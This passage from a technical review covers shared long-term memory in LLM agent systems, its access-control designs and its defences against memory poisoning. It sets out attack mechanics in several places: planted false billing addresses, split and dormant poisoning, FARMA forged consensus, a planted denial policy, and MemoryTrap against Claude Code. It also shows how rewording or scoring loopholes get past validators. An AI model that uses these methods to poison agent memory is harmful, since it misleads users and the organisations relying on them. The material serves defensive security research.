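Sharing memory saves money by avoiding searches and model calls, but it saves little on storage. Microsoft's *From Local to Production* (2026) lists the company's hosted memory service at $0.25 a month per 1,000 long-term memories. If 100 users each kept their own copy of 50 company facts, those 5,000 entries would cost $1.25 a month.

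The evidence that lessons transfer between agents is weaker. *INMS* (Gao and Zhang, 2024), an early study, tested nine agents in three groups, one each for writing poems, solving word puzzles and making plans. The agents in each group shared a pool of past prompts and answers. A model scored each new pair against a list of criteria and added it to the pool if it scored above 81.

With GPT-4o and three examples from the pool, the limerick agent's score for similarity to reference answers rose from 0.52 to 0.93 and the riddle agent's from 0.64 to 0.88, but the sonnet agent's rose only from 0.52 to 0.54. These gains are relative to having no memory. The limerick agent's own past limericks might have helped it just as much, a comparison Gao and Zhang leave to future work. They also found that one pool for all nine agents worked less well than a separate pool for each group, so wider sharing doesn't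 necessarily improve the answers.

Lum and Zhang tested a system in which one agent learned a user's preferences, another learned the user's current work, and a third answered vague questions such as "What should I focus on next?" With GPT-4o and shared memory, the answers scored 4.69 out of 5 for their use of the user's profile, compared with 1.05 when each agent had a private memory in Mem0.

That gap was almost guaranteed, because the answering agent couldn't read the profile in the private setup. Pasting all the available information about the user into the prompt is a fairer comparison. It scored 4.61, about the same as shared memory, but took 19.2 seconds per answer instead of 7.5. All three agents served the same person, so the result supports sharing between one user's agents but doesn't show a benefit from sharing between users.

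### Leaks, stale entries and deletion

A shared memory pool has more writers to trust, and each bad entry can reach more readers. It can also expose private information, since a conversation that contains a useful company fact may also mention an employee's health problem. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tested a shared memory with invented users, and warns that low leakage in such tests doesn't justify using shared memory without access control and a privacy review. It also calls for users' consent before their experience is shared, and for a way to inspect and delete what the system learned from them.

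Sharing memory can also lead to conflicting updates. Suppose two agents read a client's record at the same time. One saves a new phone number, and the other then saves its own edited copy, which still has the old number. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) identifies simultaneous writes like these as one of the main problems for shared memory. The old number could mislead everyone who contacts that client, whereas in an isolated memory it would mislead one user.

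Reading too early can cause a similar problem. Lum and Zhang's system makes an agent wait for all pending writes about the user to finish. After five seconds, the agent answers with whatever is available, which may be out of date. A developer has to choose between slower answers and occasional stale ones.

Deletion is simplest when each user has a separate memory, because the application can delete everything in it. In a shared pool, other agents may already have copied a fact into their summaries and task records. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes deletion requests that take effect in only some places and deleted records that survive in material derived from them. It also found that researchers had paid more attention to storing and retrieving memories than to controlling or removing them.

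Improving one of these properties can also make another worse. *GateMem* (2026) tests shared memory on 91 long conversations with several participants. Its 2,218 checks cover whether the agent answers authorised questions, withholds information from unauthorised people and stops using deleted information. These three goals were consistently in tension across the systems and models tested.

### How far one bad entry reaches

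A simple model shows why the number of readers matters so much. Suppose 100 users each have a 1% chance of an attacker planting a bad entry through their agent, and these chances are independent. With isolated memories, the attacker affects one user on average. If all the users share one pool, the chance of at least one bad entry is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

If every entry reaches everyone, the attacker has a 63% chance of affecting all 100 users and a 37% chance of affecting none, which averages to about 63 users.

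Smaller pools reduce the damage. If the company divides the users into ten teams of ten, each with its own pool, each pool has a $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, chance of being poisoned. On average, poisoned pools affect about ten users across the company.

The model overstates how many users an entry affects, because a search may never return it to most of them. If a bad entry instead has a 50% chance of affecting the user whose agent saved it and a 10% chance of affecting each other user who shares the pool, the average number of users affected falls to 0.5 with isolated memories and about 10 with a shared pool. The shared average is then about 20 times the isolated one, down from 63 times.

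The independence assumption can also exaggerate the gap, because agents that use the same model tend to respond similarly to the same email. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that all 100 agents accept it and a 99% chance that none does. The attacker then affects one user on average, whether or not the users share memory.

Other assumptions understate the danger. In the model, every user has the same small chance of admitting a bad entry, but one malicious user can plant an entry in a shared pool, as in MINJA. An attacker may also put more effort into poisoning a pool with 100 readers than one person's memory. The count of users also leaves out what their agents are authorized to do.

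The model also covers only a single period. If each user's 1% risk recurs every month and nobody removes bad entries, a shared pool will almost certainly contain one after a year. With isolated memories, about 11 users would have one by then. Harm grows under both designs, but the ratio of shared to isolated harm shrinks.

### Five designs

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* finds that current multi-agent frameworks usually either share all memory among agents or isolate each agent's memory. The table also lists three designs between those extremes.

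| Design | Who writes | Who reads | What is lost | How to build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated memories | Each user's agents | The same user's agents | Work already done for other users | A separate LangGraph namespace, Agent Framework scope, or LlamaIndex or AutoGen memory object for each user |
| Shared read-only library | A few reviewers | Everyone | New lessons, until a reviewer adds them | A collection that agents can search but have no tool or database permission to change |
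| Private and shared tiers | Users' agents, with a rule or model choosing the tier | The owner reads private entries, and everyone reads shared ones | Useful facts wrongly kept private | One store for each tier, with the results of both searches combined |
| Per-entry permissions | Agents allowed to write in that scope | Agents whose permissions match the entry | Simplicity, and facts with permissions that are too narrow | Permission fields on every entry, which the server checks on every read and write |
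| Fully open pool | Everyone's agents | Everyone | Privacy, and any limit on how far a bad entry spreads | One fixed namespace, index or memory object for all users |

In Microsoft Agent Framework, `FoundryMemoryProvider` gives agents access to Microsoft's hosted memory, and its `scope` setting separates users. Microsoft's example sets `scope` to `user_123`. In a real service, the value should come from each user's login, since a constant would put all users in one shared pool. Developers can also pass a user ID from their own login system in a request header instead of relying on Microsoft's identity service.

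Setting `scope` to a team's ID in Microsoft's memory service should create a pool of memories for the team, though Microsoft's example shows only per-user memory. The service, still in preview in April 2026, also works with LangGraph and lets developers inspect, edit or delete individual memories. Developers using another memory product have to check how it separates users, because the `scope` setting applies to Microsoft's service.

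A read-only library greatly reduces the number of writers. If two reviewers each had a 1% chance of admitting a bad entry, the chance of poisoning the library would be about 2%, and the attacker would affect two users on average instead of 63. The risk would be higher with a busy reviewer, because each extra submission is another chance to make a mistake.

*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a shared workspace with three roles. Owners control it, stewards can edit it, and viewers can use it with their own data but can't change the original. The workspace stores task settings and generated code instead of conversation transcripts, which limits what it can reveal about the people who made it.

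The two-tier and per-entry designs keep more of the benefit of sharing, but they depend on software to enforce the boundaries. Collaborative Memory, AIM and MemClaw each enforce them differently.

### Collaborative Memory: permission graphs

Collaborative Memory has private and shared tiers and attaches permissions to each entry. One graph links users to the agents they can use, and another links agents to resources, such as databases. Each entry has a permanent record of its creation time, the user and agents that contributed to it, and the resources they accessed.

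When agent $a$ serves user $u$ at time $t$, it can read entry $m$ only if

$$\text{agents}(m)\subseteq\text{agents}(u,t)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{resources}(m)\subseteq\text{resources}(a,t)$$

The symbol $\subseteq$ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. The user must therefore have access to every agent that contributed to the entry, and the agent must have access to every resource used to create it. The system checks current permissions on each read, so removing someone's access also hides old entries that depended on it.

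Under this rule, a finance agent with no mailbox access couldn't read the false billing address from the email, because the sorting agent used the mailbox to create that entry. This would stop the attack, but it would also hide every genuine fact the sorting agent learned from email. If the company gave the finance agent mailbox access to fix this, the false address would get through as well.

The result also depends on how an application records resources. A third agent with mailbox access might read the false address from memory and repeat it in a new entry without opening the mailbox. If the application recorded only the resources the agent used directly, the new entry would not list the mailbox, and the finance agent could read it. To prevent this, developers would have to carry over the resource list from every memory the agent used.

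In one test, Rezazadeh and colleagues gradually gave five users access to five scientific collections and then took it away. Users reached only the agents and resources they had permission to use, and accuracy rose and fell with their access. None of the three scenarios in the paper included an attacker planting false entries.

The graph check follows a fixed rule, but a language model selects what to write to the shared tier. The model is prompted to write generally useful knowledge and leave out personal details. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes could still break the policy. If the model left a private detail in a shared entry, the graph check would let anyone with the right permissions read it.

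### AIM: access control in the search index

Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a simpler two-tier system from Microsoft. A model extracts facts from each message and labels them public or private. Everyone can read public entries, but only the user who owns a private entry can read it.

AIM applies this rule inside the vector index, excluding other users' private entries before it ranks the rest by similarity. If an application filtered the results after ranking, those entries could fill the top places, leaving few or no results once they were removed. An application without the filter would show private entries to the wrong user.

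The method protects an entry only if its label is right. Johnson and colleagues tested AIM on 672 invented interactions involving 93 users, in areas such as customer support and travel planning. The best model, GPT-5.4, chose the right label 96.0% of the time. Some wrong labels would hide useful facts, and others would make private information available to everyone.

AIM was less reliable at deciding what to do with a message. The best model for this, GPT-5.4-mini, chose exactly the expected set of operations, such as creating, updating or deleting an entry, in 58.8% of interactions. Allowing for the effects of earlier mistakes on what was in memory raised its score to 70.5%. The abstract presents the 96.0% and 58.8% figures together, but no single model achieved both. GPT-5.4 chose exactly the expected set in 52.7% of interactions.

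AIM also shows how avoiding duplicates can complicate deletion. If one user has already stored a public fact, the system doesn't save it again when a second user mentions it. If the first user then deletes the entry, the second user loses a fact they also supplied.

The paper is inconsistent about who can change public entries. The design allows only the user who created an entry to update or delete it, but according to the limitations section, any user can add or edit public memories with false information. Even under the stricter rule, an attacker could add a false entry that everyone can read.

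### MemClaw: scopes and trust levels

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tests MemClaw, a hosted memory service. Three of the five authors work for its vendor, Caura.ai, so this is not an independent evaluation. However, the team reports several serious failures and has published its test program and logs.

MemClaw divides each customer's memory among groups of agents, called fleets. A writer can make an entry available to a single agent, a fleet or the whole organisation. Agents also have trust levels. Level 0 allows only reading, level 1 adds writing within the agent's own fleet, level 2 adds reading from other fleets, and level 3 adds writing to them.

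Margalit and colleagues set up four fleets of six agents and stored two secrets in each fleet. Of the agents' 164 searches for secrets they shouldn't have been able to see, 72 (44%) returned the secret. These searches used a key with access to the whole organisation and relied on a filter to limit results to the agent's fleet. In a separate test, none of 80 searches from outside a fleet found its entries. The paper doesn't explain why the two results differ.

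Another test found that an agent at trust level 1 could read another fleet's entry directly if it knew the entry's ID. The service had identified the agent correctly, but the code that returned the entry checked only whether the agent and the entry belonged to the same organisation. Caura.ai fixed this the next day, and the service blocked all 36 forbidden reads in a repeat test. The paper reports no similar fix for the search leaks.

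These failures show why every way of reading an entry needs the same permission check. A developer who tested only direct reads after the fix would have missed the search problem.

MemClaw did better at tracking who wrote each entry. Margalit and colleagues created 50 chains of four entries, with each entry derived from the one before, and traced every chain back to its first entry with the correct writers. Agents in the same fleet found new facts in 117 of 120 searches, and in a separate test a new entry was searchable about a second after MemClaw saved it.

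Correcting stored entries was harder. MemClaw has a detector that marks an old entry as outdated when a new one contradicts it, and it worked in all 90 cases where both entries were stored. But a duplicate check that runs first rejected 206 of the 400 test entries, so the detector never examined them. "The client's billing address is A" and "The client's billing address is B" have almost identical wording, so the check can reject a correction as a duplicate. The test entries were also unusually similar to one another, which probably raised the rejection rate.

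Either outcome could help an attacker. If the false address is already in memory, the duplicate check might reject the company's correction. If the true address is there first and the false one gets past the duplicate check, the detector might mark the true address as outdated because the false one is newer.

### When an authorised writer is deceived

Access control can stop a stranger from writing to a company's memory or one department from reading another's entries. It doesn't solve the confused deputy problem in the invoice example, because the sorting agent's permission to save facts about clients also lets it save a false address.

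All three systems could therefore let the attack through while working as designed. In AIM, the model would probably label the address public because colleagues need it. In MemClaw, the sorting agent could write it to a fleet that includes the finance agent. In Collaborative Memory, the finance agent could read it once the company had given that agent mailbox access.

MemClaw's provenance record would correctly name the sorting agent as the writer. Unless the application also saved the email sender's address, an investigator could trace the memory only to that trusted agent, which had worked as intended.

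*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates who can read or write from which entries should become shared. Deciding which entries to share requires checking their content, for example by calling the client on a known number before sharing a new billing address.

Such a check also has to test for the right thing, and INMS scores entries mainly for quality and relevance before sharing them. In one test, Gao and Zhang started with a pool in which 75% of the entries were heavily biased. The agents did badly at first and recovered as better entries accumulated. But Gao and Zhang had put the biased entries into the pool directly, and those entries scored only about 0 or 50, against a threshold of 81. The test doesn't show how the scorer would treat a relevant, well-written answer that contains a false billing address.

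## Defences when memory is written, read and repaired

Permission checks can't detect a false billing address, so an application also needs a way to assess what its agents remember. It can do this when an agent saves an entry, when a search returns it, or after somebody discovers the damage. The frameworks leave nearly all of this to the developer.

### What the frameworks check by default

*The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) audited LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and AutoGPT (a different project from Microsoft's AutoGen) against six principles for containing a compromised agent. Two raters worked from documentation, source code and published security research. A framework met a principle only if the protection was on by default, and none of the three met any.

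| Principle | What it requires | LangChain's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-execution separation | A policy check between the model's plan and the action | Optional, through callbacks |
| Capability scoping | Limits on a session's tools, parameters, request rate and duration | Optional tool lists, without rate limits |
| Memory integrity | A check on every write to long-term memory | Absent |
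| Layer-transition validation | Checks wherever data passes from one stage to the next | Optional, for some stages |
| Authenticated communication | Verifiable credentials on messages between agents | Absent |
| Runtime monitoring | Automatic detection of unusual behaviour | Optional tracing, without detection |

All three failed on memory integrity, though the Agents SDK failed because it had no memory layer of its own. The audit records whether a mechanism exists, not how well it works, and it didn't cover LlamaIndex or AutoGen.

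To test the effect of one bad memory entry, the researchers built an agent that approved or denied invented welfare claims, using LangChain's old `ConversationBufferMemory`. At the eleventh of 40 claims, they saved a false policy note to deny applicants from Region B with incomes under $30,000. With a small Qwen model, the agent wrongly denied 88.9% of eligible Region B applicants. Its accuracy over all regions fell from 90.8% to 55.8%, a drop that ordinary monitoring should catch.

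In a second test, which used a five-part eligibility rule, the damage was easier to overlook. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongful denials in Region B rose from 0% to 75%, but overall accuracy fell only from 100% to 92.5%, a difference of six claims out of 80. With GPT-4o-mini, wrongful denials rose from 25% to 87.5%, and accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90%. Each model had only one run per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

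Hossain and colleagues put a validator in front of the function that saves memories. It rejects outside text that isn't valid JSON or that tries to override a policy, and it rejects any text that appears to deny benefits to a group. The validator eliminated the targeted errors on four of the five models and cut them to 16.7% on GPT-4o-mini. It took less than 0.02 milliseconds per write.

The validator did well partly because its patterns fit the attack. They would miss the false billing address, which neither overrides a policy nor targets a group. The email would fail the JSON test because it is plain text, but so would every genuine email. If the mail tool returned JSON, the false address would pass. If an agent restated the claim first, the validator would treat it as the agent's own text and skip the tests for outside material. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that rewording can defeat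 their patterns. They also offer a proof that checking writes and actions together prevents lasting harm from a single poisoning step, but it assumes that the validator rejects every malicious write.

*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) tested AutoGen as well. After an attacker planted a false claim in the session's memory, agents repeated it in 92.6% of responses on LangGraph, 78.0% on LangChain and 92.8% on AutoGen. They never produced the claim without the injection. It is easier to make an agent repeat a claim than take a harmful action, so these rates are a rough upper estimate of how often the same attack would lead to harmful actions.

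The table shows where a developer can add checks.

| Stage | LangGraph | LlamaIndex | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | In the memory tool or background job, before `store.put` | In a custom memory block, before it saves flushed messages | In the application, before it calls `add` |
| Reading | Between `search` and the prompt | In the block, or in a processing step after the vector search | In a custom memory class, before it adds results to the context |
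| Repair | In the store and in the thread's checkpoints | In the block, its vector store and the message database | In the memory object and any saved state |

A check on LangGraph's store doesn't cover the conversation history, because the checkpointer saves tool results without calling `store.put`.

### Labels, quarantine and approval

A source label records who supplied a piece of text and through which tool. The program should write this label, because a model may misidentify the source or record a false one supplied by an attacker. In LangGraph the label can go in the entry's content, and in AutoGen it can go in the entry's metadata. LlamaIndex's fact block stores only a list of facts, so it needs a custom replacement to hold labels.

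Trust labels don't block anything by themselves, but later checks depend on them, and they have to carry over when an entry is rewritten. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that gives each entry a signed trust label and records which earlier entries it came from. A content filter can't trace a summary back to poisoned text, because the agent's own model wrote the summary and it looks like any other. The signature stops an intruder from changing a label in the database undetected, but it can't correct a label that was wrong from the start.

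With labels in place, an application can quarantine outside claims. The design in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) keeps untrusted candidate memories apart from trusted ones, and the program controls which candidates become trusted. The false billing address would stay among the candidates, where the finance agent doesn't search. In LangGraph, the two groups could have separate namespaces, as long as no search uses a prefix that covers both. The design limits flexibility because trusted memory accepts only structured entries with little authority over the agent.

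A simpler rule is to keep tool output out of long-term memory. An AutoGen application can pass only the user's messages to `add`, and a LlamaIndex block can skip messages with the tool role. This stops text in emails and web pages from entering memory directly. It doesn't block text that the user pastes in, claims that the agent repeats in its own answer, or the prefilled prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The agent also forgets everything useful that it reads through tools, which is a serious drawback for an email assistant.

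An application built with LangGraph, LlamaIndex or AutoGen can ask a person to approve payment details, contact addresses and standing instructions before it saves them. LangGraph can pause a run for this approval. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes PerMIT, a system in which the user confirms an exact value for a particular tool. If the user approved one billing address for an invoicing tool, that approval would not cover a different address or another tool.

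The confirmation should come through a separate button or form. In the tests by Dash and colleagues, planted text could turn a user's "yes" to another question into permission to save, so a reply in the chat is weak evidence of consent. Even a form protects the company only if the employee verifies the address independently. People who get frequent requests will also learn to approve them without reading. None of the studies here measured how often people catch false entries this way or how long it takes them.

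### Scoring risk before saving

Approving every entry doesn't scale, so some systems have a model score the risk. *When Agents Remember Too Much*, the study behind the GhostWriter attack, tests AM-Sentry, a defence that applies a policy when an agent saves memories and screens them when it retrieves them. Torres and colleagues ran it with four models and five memory systems, including Mem0 and Letta. It wraps the memory system, so a developer could place it at the writing and reading points listed above.

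AM-Sentry has three policies. The most lenient asks a model only whether an entry will be useful. The middle policy has a model give four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary code then calculates

$$U=0.6u+0.4r \qquad\qquad V=t(1-o)$$

Here $u$ is future usefulness and $r$ is reliability. The type score $t$ is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a plain fact. The origin score $o$ is 1 for the user, 0.8 for a colleague's email, 0.5 for a client's and 0.2 for an untrusted sender's. The policy saves the entry if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

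If the model rates the outsider's billing notice as essential but unreliable and classes it as contact details, then $U=0.6\times1+0.4\times0=0.6$ and $V=0.1\times(1-0.2)=0.08$, so the policy saves the false address. $V$ can never exceed $t$, so the risk rule can't reject contact details or facts from any source. An instruction from the same outsider has $V=0.8$ and fails, but the same instruction from a client's account has $V=0.5$ and can pass.

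This helps explain the middle policy's weak results. In tests with polite, factual attack emails, the policy still saved 70% to 84% of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and at best 71% with GPT-5.4-mini.

The strictest policy first checks whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour, and rejects it if the safety score is below 0.6. It then considers the source, sensitivity, contradictions and other factors. If the entry passes, a second model checks whether the attacker appears to have manipulated the first. This policy let an average of 15% of the attacks into memory with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini. With Llama 3.1 8B it let in 77%, because that model had trouble following the stricter format.

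The retrieval screen uses a model to examine each entry that a search returns and remove irrelevant entries, instructions from untrusted sources, unverifiable outside claims, and statements that contradict trusted information. Together with the strictest policy, the screen cut the rate at which attacks changed the agent's behaviour to below 12% on three models and to 20% on Llama. Without a defence, the average was about 60%.

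Torres and colleagues measured usefulness with an invented working week of 32 emails and calendar events, some of which updated earlier ones. On A-MEM, the screen or the strictest policy lowered the score for matching reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the score hardly changed on DeepSeek. Llama blocked many legitimate memories, and ExpeL, which stores records of past tasks, seemed to lose more usefulness as the policy became stricter.

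These results don't show how well the defence would work in an office. The strict policy might reject a genuine notice of a new address, because that can also change what the agent does, and the study doesn't report a separate rate for such mistakes. It also doesn't report delays, although an entry that passes the strict policy needs two model calls before the agent can save it, and retrieval needs more calls. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and didn't test the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

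AM-Sentry handled politely worded attacks better than PromptArmor, a prompt-injection detector. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of attacks that gave orders but only 6% of those phrased as facts or polite requests. Dash and colleagues found a similar weakness.

### Entries that are harmless one at a time

A policy that judges each entry separately can miss an attack that depends on several. Gao and colleagues tested this with their benchmark *MemPoison*, which shares its name with the trigger attack by Wang and colleagues but is a separate work. It contains 1,227 cases that the researchers checked by hand, in three groups:

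- **Direct attacks** use one plainly false record, such as a claim that a company's software service has moved to the attacker's address.
- **Split attacks** spread the claim over several records. One mentions that the company has two servers, another describes the new one as faster, and a third gives its address. An agent that retrieves all three may choose the attacker's server.
- **Dormant attacks** wait for a particular task. An instruction to copy an outsider on the month-end financial report has no effect until someone asks for that report.

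The table shows the share of cases where the agent's answer matched the attacker's target, averaged over ten models. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers when the defence is running and memory contains no poison.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | All attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 93.7% |
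| Model as judge before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% | 93.8% |
| Memory sanitisation | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 27.3% | 93.0% |
| Ranking by source reliability | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% | 94.0% |
| Filter for unusual wording | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| Combined checks on writing and reading | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 93.8% |

The consistency check stopped nearly all direct attacks, but more than a fifth of split and dormant attacks still worked. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot because the harm in those entries appears only in combination or in a later task. That describes the mechanism fairly, but the check still prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in both the split and dormant groups.

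Ranking by source, by contrast, cut split attacks by two-thirds but barely affected direct ones, probably because a split attack needs the search to return every piece. When all the pieces passed the write checks and a search returned them together, they changed the answer in 83.6% of cases.

Combining the defences reduced the overall rate to 10.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. The filter for unusual wording stopped few attacks and lost a third of the correct answers. However, clean accuracy does not capture every false rejection, because a wrongly rejected memory affects it only if a test question needs that memory.

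### Checking what a search returns

A developer can rank by source in a simple way by multiplying an entry's similarity to the request by a trust value $T$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{score}(q,e)=T(e)\times\mathrm{sim}(q,e)$$

In the earlier vector-search example, the program returned the two entries with the highest similarity, the planted entry (1.00) and the true billing address (0.80), and left out the rule to confirm changes by phone (0.60). If each similarity is multiplied by a trust value of 1 for company records and 0.5 for outside text, the planted entry drops to 0.50 and the phone rule returns to the prompt. With a value of 0.7 for outside text, the planted entry would still rank above the phone rule. If a summariser had saved the false address as the company's own fact, it would keep its full score and rank first.

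The program has to apply the trust values to more entries than it uses. A LangGraph application might fetch 20 results, rescore them and keep two, because rescoring only the top two would never recover the phone rule. Genuine information from outsiders, such as a client's change of address, will also rank lower until someone verifies it.

Extra data about entries can also make an agent more useful. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that stores a checker's verdict on each past task and uses it to rank, merge and retire memories. On WebArena, a test of web tasks, the system completed 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points more tasks than ReasoningBank, an earlier memory method. These gains came from handling ordinary mistakes in memory, as the test involved no attacker.

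### A-MemGuard: comparing lines of reasoning

A-MemGuard, a separate defence with a similar name, has the model reason from each retrieved memory and measures how far each line of reasoning diverges from the consensus (*Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, 2026). It filters out memories whose reasoning is an outlier, then saves the failure as a "lesson" in a second memory that the agent consults when it revises later actions.

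Suppose an agent retrieves five records of past invoices. Four lead it to send the new invoice to the client's usual address, and a planted one leads it to send the invoice elsewhere. A-MemGuard would remove the planted record because it leads to a different address from the other four. It could therefore catch entries with harmless-looking wording that a filter on individual texts would miss.

A-MemGuard needs several genuine memories that bear on the same decision. With only one record, it has no consensus to compare against, and the adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check. Torres and colleagues consider A-MemGuard unsuitable for memories that store facts, which don't contain comparable lines of reasoning. For example, a billing address and a rule about phone calls lead to different steps even when both are true.

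An attacker can also create a false consensus. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack called FARMA that fills memory with consistent forged entries until the genuine ones look like the exceptions. The paper reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks with few entries, such as MemoryGraft, but fails against FARMA. This result comes from a paper promoting a rival defence, but any majority vote has the same weakness. An agent can add to the false majority itself by saving a record each time it sends an invoice to the false address.

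*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. These figures are second-hand. The survey also describes A-MemGuard as checking entries before they are saved, whereas the other accounts place the check at retrieval. A check at retrieval has to reason from each entry separately, so the computation it needs should rise with the number of entries returned.

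In LangGraph, the comparison would run after `search` returns and before the final prompt is built. AutoGen would need a custom memory class that can call a model. LlamaIndex's vector block returns two large batches by default, which is too few for a meaningful majority, so a developer would have to store smaller entries and retrieve more of them.

### Presenting memory as quoted data

An entry that passes every check can still be false, so its position in the prompt matters. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that many agents appeared to trust retrieved memory instead of checking it again. A developer can keep memory out of the system message, enclose each entry in delimiters that its text can't imitate, and give its source and date. The developer can also use the system message to instruct the model to treat these entries as information, never as commands.

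LangGraph developers write this part of the prompt themselves. LlamaIndex developers need a custom block that returns separate messages, and AutoGen developers need to replace `ListMemory`.

Quoting memory as information rather than instructions should work best against planted instructions. An agent can follow that rule exactly and still misuse a false billing address, because the address is information. An agent told not to take orders from memory might also ignore a user's standing request for metric units. Warnings can fail too, and the agents in Dash and colleagues' tests often saved planted text despite one. No study described here measures the effect of quoting alone.

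### Expiry, versions and logs

Checks will miss some poisoned entries, and expiry limits how long those can do harm. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory that an application no longer needs. A developer might delete unverified claims from outsiders after a week but keep a user's stated preferences for a year. Expiry doesn't stop an attack that succeeds within the week, and it also deletes true claims that nobody verified in time.

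An expiry rule for memory entries should measure age from when the agent first received the claim. If each retrieval or rewrite resets that age, a poisoned entry that is used often may never expire. In LlamaIndex and AutoGen, the application usually has to enforce such a rule itself, using dates stored with the entries.

Versioning keeps the old value when a new one arrives. If the false address replaces the true one under the same key in LangGraph's store, the company needs another copy to restore the true address. A developer can save each version under a new key and mark which one is current. Checkpoints don't solve this problem, because they record a thread's state, and returning to an earlier one leaves the store unchanged.

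Audit logs help a team find which version of the memory was bad. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a graph that connects tool calls, retrieved memories and the inputs that produced them. In its example, the agent saves what looks like a maintenance rule but is an attacker's command to delete the agent's files. After the files disappear, an investigator can trace the tool call back to the retrieved memory and then to the outside text it came from.

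A memory log has to cover more than one session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that planting a malicious entry looks like a normal write and the later harm begins with a normal read, so neither session contains the whole attack. Useful records include the entry's ID, its source, the sessions that retrieved it and the actions that followed. These records don't prevent an attack, and they create another store of private text to secure and eventually delete.

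### Removing an entry and everything built on it

Deleting the false address saved in session 4 doesn't remove the copy in the record of the invoice sent in session 9. Finding such copies requires each entry to list its parents, meaning the messages and memories the agent used to create it. The program can then find every entry that lists the bad one as a parent, and repeat the search on each result until it finds no new entries.

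When a stored record is bad, it is safer to withdraw the entries that depend on it from search before deleting them. A summary that draws on nine good facts and one bad one, for example, could return after a model rebuilds it from the nine. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a similar method in Zep Agent Skills, which links each stored skill to the task records that support it. If someone deletes one of those records, the system withdraws the dependent skills until it can repair them.

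Parent lists can easily become too broad. Suppose an agent retrieves five memories whenever it creates a new one and lists all five as parents. If 10% of the entries it retrieves descend from the poison, and the choices are independent, the chance that a new entry has at least one such parent is

$$1-0.9^5\approx0.41$$

A rollback would then withdraw many entries that the poison never influenced. Listing only the memories the model cites would reduce the number, but would miss any it used without citing.

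Investigators can test influence by running a task again without certain entries. Gao and colleagues write $\Delta_i$ for how much the answer changes when they remove entry $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ for the change when they remove entries $i$ and $j$ together. The interaction between the two is

$$\Omega_{ij}=\Delta_i+\Delta_j-\Delta_{ij}$$

A removal scores 1 if it corrects the answer and 0 if the answer stays wrong. If an attack needs two pieces, removing either one corrects the answer, so $\Omega=1+1-1=1$. If the session 4 entry and the session 9 record both contain the false address, removing only one leaves the answer wrong, so $\Omega=0+0-1=-1$. A team that tested these entries by removing them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither caused the error.

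Removing poisoned entries works well once the team knows which ones they are. Gao and colleagues had planted the poison themselves, so they didn't have to search for it. When they removed it, 95.7% of the wrong answers caused by direct attacks became clean, as did 88.9% of those caused by split attacks and 92.2% of those caused by dormant ones.

Where the records needed for this are missing, the team can restore a snapshot from before the attack, if someone knows roughly when it began. This also removes every genuine memory saved since then, and it can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an invoice. LangGraph users have to restore the store and deal with affected threads separately. If a LlamaIndex application archived its messages in a persistent database, it can rebuild its fact list from them, leaving out the hostile one. In AutoGen, saved team states may contain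 copies of the hostile content, which return when the application loads those states.

### OWASP's guidance on memory poisoning

OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists memory and context poisoning as ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry argues that stored context deserves the same scrutiny as credentials and code that an agent can run. This applies to summaries, retrieved text and local configuration files as well as the main memory store.

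The post illustrates the risk with MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A user copied a software project and approved installing the packages it needed. Malicious content from the project then reached the agent's persistent memory and system prompt, where it could influence work on other projects. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. OWASP considers this the right fix for that attack route but warns that other tools may still trust stored context too readily.

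*OWASP ASI06*, security vendor PointGuard AI's account of the category, lists five defences: checking content before saving, separating users and customers, scoring provenance, letting unverified entries decay, and having people review high-risk retrievals. These match the approaches above, but PointGuard AI sells products that provide some of them.

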